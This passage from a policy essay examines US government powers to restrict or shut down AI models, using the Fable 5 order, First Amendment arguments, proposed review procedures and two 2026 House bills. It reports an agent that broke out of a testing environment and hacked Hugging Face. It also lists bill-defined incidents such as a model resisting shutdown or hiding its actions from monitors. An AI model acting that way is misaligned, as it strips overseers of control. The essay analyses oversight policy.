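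She could still call the company and ask for a favour, or use another statute, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls on Fable 5. The narrow draft limits only the power it creates. But if she calls, the company's lawyers can at least tell her that the rule doesn't cover leaflets.

### Drift

In May 2026, newspapers reported that the White House was considering reviews of AI models before release. Loesel (2026) predicted in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* how the conditions for approval might change. Officials would first ask a developer to show that its model has safeguards against helping users build a cyberweapon. Later they might ask it to show that the model doesn't produce "outputs we consider harmful", and eventually to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

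Each of Loesel's steps looks small, but together they move the rule from abilities to content and then to opinions. If the definition covered only abilities, officials would have to go back to the legislature before taking the second step. Under the loose draft, officials write the licence conditions themselves, so they could take that step without the legislature.

Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, uses China as his example of drift, but this is weaker evidence than he suggests because China's rules for chatbots had political aims from the start. He also thinks that a government checkpoint will "inevitably" become a political tool, but Britain's Internet Watch Foundation never took on political material. He would instead have developers keep submitting models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body. This avoids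 a formal power to refuse approval, but a voluntary arrangement may give developers no binding definition to rely on when officials start asking about something else.

### Are a model's answers speech?

An American court might strike down the loose draft, but that depends partly on whether the First Amendment protects what a model writes. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that the First Amendment gives these outputs only limited protection.

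He first argues that nobody can specify a model's answers in advance, because the model learns its own rules in training and those rules are too complex to read. Effective safety laws therefore have to regulate outputs directly. If the Constitution fully protected those outputs, the laws might face strict scrutiny or the *Brandenburg* test, which lets the government punish advocacy only if the speaker intends imminent lawless action and is likely to cause it. Instructions for a virus that takes months to make might not meet that test.

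Salib then argues that no one with First Amendment rights is speaking when a model produces output. The model has no constitutional rights. The developer isn't speaking, because it built the model to produce almost anything, including opinions it rejects. The user isn't speaking either, because the user asked for something new, and an answer isn't the questioner's speech. A company's speech rights come from the people in it, so the company can't have a right here that none of them has.

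That leaves two weaker protections. People have an interest in hearing what a model produces, but Salib thinks the government can restrict a model's output if it has a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason. People also use models as tools for their own writing, and restrictions on such tools must pass intermediate scrutiny, a more demanding test. He expects rules against deadly outputs to survive most easily, rules on deceptive outputs to need more careful drafting, and rules on bigoted outputs to have the most trouble.

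The listener's test would do little to stop a pretext. The Supreme Court used similar words in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), after the government refused to admit Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. Officials cited his conduct on an earlier visit, and the Court declined to examine whether that was the real reason.

Other precedents favour listeners more strongly. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign propagandists had no First Amendment rights. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also starts its defence with the right to information. Salib's claim about developers is open to question too, because although developers can't choose each answer,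 they deliberately choose which topics a model should refuse and how it should handle controversy.

FIRE has argued for full protection in court. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots, died by suicide. WUFT (2025) reports that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", but let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The following month, FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that denying the output was speech would have devastating consequences for First Amendment rights. Elsewhere FIRE warned that "nothing would stop government officials from just mandating outputs". This overstates the danger, since Salib's weaker protections would still apply, but an official might try it.

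Full protection also has drawbacks. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, describes two people who needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that an encyclopaedia had identified as safe. They sued the publisher, and an appeals court ruled against them in 1991. If courts treated a chatbot like that book, a developer might owe nothing for a similar mistake. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison seek a middle position in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025). They argue that the First Amendment doesn't protect every output of a general-purpose model, but they don't claim that it protects none.

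*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that even if courts protected AI outputs as speech, a licensing system could survive with clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. Tests for dangerous conduct, such as a model seeking power or deceiving its overseers, would be the easiest to defend because a court might treat them as content-neutral.

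A ban on bioweapon instructions might face strict scrutiny, but they think it could pass. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups. They are less sure that a court would accept a rule based on the risk of losing control of AI, because it might find that risk too abstract. They also compare blocking bioweapon instructions to banning conduct, which looks riskier since *Chiles*, in which the Court refused to treat a counsellor's words as conduct.

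Mark and Scher work for organisations that worry about catastrophic AI risks, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the constitutional obstacles. They advise lawmakers to assume that courts will protect AI outputs strongly, and to draft accordingly. Their advice holds even if Salib is right. A loosely worded statute will probably fail after years of litigation if courts do protect outputs strongly. If protection is weak, the wording of the statute is one of the few things that can stop an official from using it to suppress a political leaflet.

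### What a tight definition misses

Salib objects to this advice, arguing that a law written to survive strict review will deliver less safety. SB 53 already shows how that can happen. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision, so a criminal who used a model step by step to shut down a power grid would seem to fall outside it. Officials feared something close to this from Fable 5 less than a year after the law passed. The law's threshold also applies to a single incident, so a fraud that took $1,000 from each of two million people in separate incidents would cost them $2 billion without counting as a catastrophe. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller models, which the law doesn't cover, might also become dangerous and require further legislation.

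Legislators can close gaps like the first one by naming the missing act, as the tight draft does with attacks on critical infrastructure, and this restricts no political speech. A bigger problem is that AI can acquire a new ability faster than a legislature can hold a vote. As a compromise, the law could let an agency add a dangerous ability to the rule for a few months, after which the addition would lapse unless the legislature approved it. The agency would be forbidden from adding any category of content. People might still be unprotected while officials work out what the new ability is.

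Mass manipulation is harder to define in a way that excludes political speech, because both are meant to change people's minds. Officials can also call true statements harmful. In FIRE's *People want AI regulation*, the head of The Future of Free Speech describes what happened when Gemini responded that Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi had been accused of policies that some experts called fascist. The Indian government accused Google of breaking the law, and for much of 2024 Google restricted Gemini's factual answers about Modi.

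A narrower rule could forbid deception about who is speaking or how to vote, such as running thousands of AI accounts that pose as local voters or sending people a false polling date. This rule passes Kagan's test because it applies in the same way whichever party benefits. It would not cover a popular chatbot that openly nudged millions of users towards one party with accurate but selective arguments. Some people will think that gap is too large, but closing it would require an official to decide which true arguments distort voters' beliefs.

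The public seems to want protection from both misinformation and government censorship. In a FIRE poll from May 2025, 41 percent of respondents thought protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech in politics. Sixty-nine percent were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials, so at least a tenth held both views. A legislature could respond to both concerns by requiring developers to measure and publish how persuasive their models are, without letting regulators block a release because a model is persuasive.

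## Checks on how officials use a safety power

A narrow definition does little to restrain officials if nobody can find out how they applied it. Outsiders still don't know which standard Fable 5 failed in June 2026, or what satisfied the Commerce Department when it lifted its order. Several policy writers have since proposed procedures for the next case, and applying them to the Fable order is a good way to test them because its dates are public.

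The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) makes the most specific proposal. The government would have to write a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a model. It would have to send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

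Under these rules, the committees would have received the finding by the evening of Sunday 14 June, two days after the letter. The order lasted about 19 days, so it would have ended before its expiry date of 12 July. The Atlantic Council argues that a time limit would have kept the order from becoming an "open-ended bargaining chip". This is partly right, since Anthropic would have known how long it might have to wait. But a company losing customers every day can't easily wait a month, so the finding and the notification would have mattered more.

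### Criteria, testers and findings

Published criteria let a company plan and let outsiders judge whether officials followed their own rules. The Atlantic Council wants the criteria to specify which abilities trigger a review, how officials distinguish a flaw that a company can patch from a national emergency, how much notice the company gets and how it can appeal. Trump's June order leaves the threshold to a classified test. The Atlantic Council's proposal would keep some technical details secret but publish the standard itself.

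In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado proposes adding a common rating system for jailbreaks, the prompting tricks that get past a model's safeguards. It would work like the public catalogue of software flaws, so that regulators and developers would mean the same thing by "severe risk".

Publishing a standard achieves little if it is vague. Apple publishes its guidelines, but their wording about "mean-spirited" content was loose enough for Apple to justify removing ICEBlock.

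If one agency tests AI models and another enforces the rules, an official who wants a particular result can't also write the evidence for it. The Pentagon's memo on Anthropic came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the disputed contract. The Atlantic Council proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security restrict a model only after the centre has made a written finding. But both agencies are part of the Commerce Department, so the secretary who signed the June letter would oversee both.

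Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, concedes that the centre is vulnerable to political pressure because the commerce secretary can fire its leaders at will. He proposes building an independent agency around it, with fixed terms for its leaders, protected funding and several competing outside evaluators. The centre has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, while one estimate Rasser cites is that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. Fixed terms may protect the agency less than he hopes, since Trump has fired Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission despite their fixed terms.

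A written finding commits officials to a reason before they learn how well it will withstand scrutiny. Judge Lin could compare Michael's memo with the government's later arguments. Officials can undermine this check by copying the statute's words into the finding, or by writing it after the decision, as Michael did. A late finding can still be useful if a judge gets to read it.

### Notice, appeal and the courts

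According to Maldonado, the government presented its evidence about Fable 5 verbally. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that produced a harmful result. A written notice would at least have settled what officials told the company.

Maldonado recommends the procedure that security researchers already follow with software flaws. The finder tells the maker in confidence and allows a fixed time for a repair. Regulators step in only if the repair fails, and they could start with something milder than a shutdown, such as extra safeguards on the one dangerous ability. Officials eventually accepted a narrower arrangement for Mythos 5, which let roughly 100 vetted American institutions use it again.

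Rasser proposes a similar series of steps, from a patch for a narrow jailbreak up to an emergency order for an acute threat. This also limits political leverage, because an official who must start by asking for a patch has less power to pressure a company over unrelated matters than one who can shut down the whole product immediately.

An appeal to the official who made the decision is unlikely to change much. Courts are more independent but slow. Lin moved quickly in the supply-chain case, but her first order still came 27 days after Hegseth's announcement. The Fable order ended about a week before a court moving at that speed would have blocked it.

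Customers may be more willing to sue than developers, who will need officials' goodwill for their next model. According to Rasser, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order on 23 June, arguing that it "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Legion said that losing access was making its business less viable. A law that lets only the developer appeal would give customers who lose the service no right to do so.

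### Telling Congress and setting an end date

Notifying Congress creates a record outside the executive branch and lets legislators ask questions, but it doesn't give them the power to stop an official's action. Members of the minority party can do this too, as Representative Raskin did when he pressed Apple about ICEBlock.

American law on national emergencies shows how this check can weaken. In the 1970s, Congress gave itself a way to restrain presidents' emergency powers, but a 1983 Supreme Court case made it much weaker, according to Dayton's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*. The Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without sending a measure to the president, who can veto it. Congress therefore usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

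Expiry dates can become a formality too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* reports that 34 national emergencies were in effect in 2019. The oldest concerned Iran, and the president had just renewed it for another year, 40 years after it began. The Atlantic Council would require new evidence for a renewal, which is a stronger check than a signature alone, but it doesn't say who would decide whether the evidence was new. If officials decide, they will be judging their own evidence.

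The ARTICLE ONE Act, the bill that the Federation described, would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it. The Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations anyway. Even so, the bill would have required a public vote in Congress to continue an emergency, whereas under current law a president can continue one if Congress does nothing. An AI law could let officials renew an order once and require Congress's approval after that.

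### The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 would create emergency powers over AI models. Days earlier, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had reported that an autonomous AI agent had hacked it. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent was running on OpenAI models that had broken out of a testing environment.

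The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model resisting a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include "loss of control", when a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

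The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could use it when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition of catastrophe closely follows California's SB 53. It also covers help with a "cyber weapon" that isn't publicly available, so it would apply when a criminal directs the model step by step, a case SB 53 seems to miss.

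An order under the FRONTIER Act would have two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the risk, and it would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding for each renewal.

| Check | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
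| Separate evaluator | Not required, though the Secretary must consult two other officials | Not required, though the Secretary must consult an under secretary whom the Secretary appoints |
| Written reasons | In a report to Congress | A preliminary basis at first, and a full finding for a final order |
| Chance to respond | The company may petition within 48 hours, and five days of silence counts as a refusal | Notice and time to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent, then a hearing |
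| Court review | Appeals court in Washington, if the company files within 60 days | Trial court in Washington, but only after a final order |
| Notice to Congress | Required, with no deadline | Within three days |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Publication | Not required | Final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions |
| Notice to users | The company must tell them where practicable | Not required |

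The Kill Switch Act would not have covered Fable 5. A tester got past the model's safeguards and the model did what the tester asked, which isn't one of the incidents the bill lists. The bill is narrow in that it applies only after a listed incident has happened, but its definition of lost control has no minimum severity. If a chatbot began praising one party when its developer had intended it to be neutral, an official could argue that the model was pursuing an unintended goal.

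The bill's greatest risk to political speech comes from a clause requiring developers to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the model's terms of service. An emergency order could require them to suspend such an account. AI companies' rules on disinformation are often vague, so this could include an account that writes political leaflets. The order could come only after a covered incident and would have to be proportionate to it. These limits help, but deleting the words "terms of service" would remove the problem with little loss of safety.

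The FRONTIER Act has more checks, but most of them apply only once an order is final. If the June order had been a provisional order under this bill, Congress would have known about it by 15 June. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing, at which the Secretary would have had to hand over the information behind the order and show "adequate evidence" for it. But the Secretary would have had up to 30 days to decide, and the order would probably have ended before the decision. No full finding or publication would have been required.

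The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order follows, so an order that officials withdraw or allow to lapse would ordinarily never come before a judge. The exception is for claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether this would cover a developer who accepts that the law is constitutional but claims that officials used it to punish criticism. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that allows immediate review of any claim of retaliation. The bill does stop the Secretary from issuing one provisional order after another on the same facts.

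Neither bill had become law by late October, when Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, wrote that it was still unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut down and when that would be justified. The House had referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further step by early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, hoped a committee would add language on containing models and vote on the bill that month. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

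### Why a disclaimer is weak protection

The disclaimer in Trump's order of 2 June did not prevent the export-control letter ten days later, because the power over exports came from Congress, not from the order. A president can also replace an executive order at any time.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, takes no position on whether the June decision was wise, but argues that Congress should replace such improvised powers with legislation because they were never designed for frontier AI. A new law would help only if it also stopped officials from using the older powers. The Kill Switch Act doesn't, so the Commerce Department could still send another letter after it passed.

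The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction that ignored the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This is much stronger than a disclaimer, but it depends on the reason officials give. If they claimed a smaller danger, such as foreigners using a model to obtain controlled technical information, they could argue that the Act's procedure didn't apply and use export controls, with no hearing and no expiry.

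A developer could reply that the stated ground was a pretext, but it would have to prove that, probably without the internal documents. A safer clause would cover any federal order that cuts off public access to a model because of what the model can do. Ordinary laws, such as those on fraud and copyright, would still apply.

### Secrecy, speed and silence

Most of these checks don't require publication, so they can work even when officials object that the evidence would show attackers how to defeat a model's safeguards. Congressional committees can read classified reports, and judges can examine secret evidence in private. Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex allowed. Secrecy is a harder problem for the company, which can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer everything the Secretary relied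 on, with no express exception for classified material, but officials would probably press for one before the bill passed.

An attacker can do a lot of damage while officials are writing a finding. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order and a full written determination within 30 days. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even though developers spend months probing their own models, because reviewers would only be checking one specific claim against test results they already had from before the model's release.

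That reply depends on the earlier testing having happened and on the centre having enough staff. Otherwise, the law could let officials act first and justify themselves within days, but an unjustified order does its harm during those days. The best compromise is probably to let unreviewed orders last only a very short time. A 14-day limit would have ended the Fable order or forced a finding, while the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit would not have.

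Companies may also tell the government less if what they disclose can get their product switched off. The Atlantic Council would set review thresholds that don't depend on what firms volunteer. Maldonado would keep reports of severe flaws confidential. The FRONTIER Act relies more on compulsion, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for developers that don't report serious incidents. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor, who must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Compulsion seems better for grave dangers, because a company can decline to volunteer information. But it won't produce the informal early warnings that engineers share when they aren't sure what they have found.

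Confidentiality can hide improper demands as easily as software flaws, and employees are often the only people who could reveal those demands. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the FRONTIER Act, points out that the bill contains no protection for whistleblowers, although another 2026 proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, included it.

### Requests that never become orders

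None of these checks applies when an official makes an informal request to a platform. In 2022, London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a drill music video on Instagram, and Meta took it down under its own rules. The Oversight Board reversed the removal and found that the police had made 286 requests to platforms about drill music in a year, 255 of which led to removals. The Board told Meta to publish data on officials' requests to enforce its own rules, as well as on legal orders, and to check the data for bias.

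AI developers could publish the same information about requests to change a model's answers. A total alone would reveal little, so each entry should name the agency, the subject and what the company did, with publication delayed where an investigation requires it. Companies could still leave out a remark made in a meeting by choosing not to call it a request. A stronger rule would require officials to make such requests in writing and log them for later publication. The government can impose that rule on its own staff without raising any question about companies' speech rights.

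Companies could also tell users when an official demand has shaped what they see. In 2021 the Board asked Meta to tell people whether a removal followed a government request. A similar notice would have told Gemini users that Google restricted its answers about Narendra Modi after a government complaint, so they could look elsewhere.

This works best for filters, because a company can attach a message to each filter it adds. It works badly for changes made in training, because a model's explanations of its own refusals are unreliable. For those changes, the developer would have to publish the demand in the documents released with each version of the model. A government may forbid even that, but the developer could still report that it isn't free to explain some restrictions in a particular country.

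### Card networks and app stores

Courts and legislatures can bind officials because constitutions and statutes limit what officials may do. Those limits don't apply to private companies such as Mastercard, which can object to a game without a written finding. The injunction over the Eyes Up app stops officials from pressuring Apple, but Apple can still keep the app out of its store.

A legislature could still require large gatekeepers to follow a fair procedure without telling them what to carry. The EU's Digital Services Act already does this for online platforms, including app stores. Platforms must tell users why they removed something and, where relevant, whether the decision followed someone else's complaint. Users can appeal through the platform's internal complaints system and then to an outside dispute body. The Act doesn't cover card networks' rules for shops.

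Apple didn't tell Joshua Aaron which agency had contacted it about ICEBlock or what the agency had said, and he needed those facts to dispute the app's removal. A useful rule would require the company to say who asked. It would also require card networks, or the shop's bank, to identify the product and the clause it broke. Itch.io might then have hidden a few games while it argued about them, instead of more than 20,000.

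The work of explaining removals depends heavily on what the rule covers. Texas and Florida both passed laws requiring the largest social media companies to explain their removals to users. The companies pointed out in court that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in three months. One appeals court upheld the Texas requirement and another blocked Florida's, and the Supreme Court set aside both rulings in 2024 without settling the question. Explaining app removals is much more manageable, since Apple removed fewer than five apps a day at governments' request in 2024.

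Explanations can also help fraudsters adjust their methods, and banks are often forbidden to tell customers that they suspect a crime. Any rule requiring explanations would need exceptions for both cases, and a company could use those exceptions to hide a political decision. An outside reviewer who can see the confidential reason would reduce that risk. Small shops should probably be exempt, since itch.io would have struggled to answer thousands of appeals in a week.

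A duty to carry all lawful products would protect speakers more, but it would make an official decide which refusals were political, as Trump's fair-banking order does. A duty to explain refusals gives officials less power to abuse, but it may not bring an app back, because a company can state its reason, hear the appeal and refuse again.
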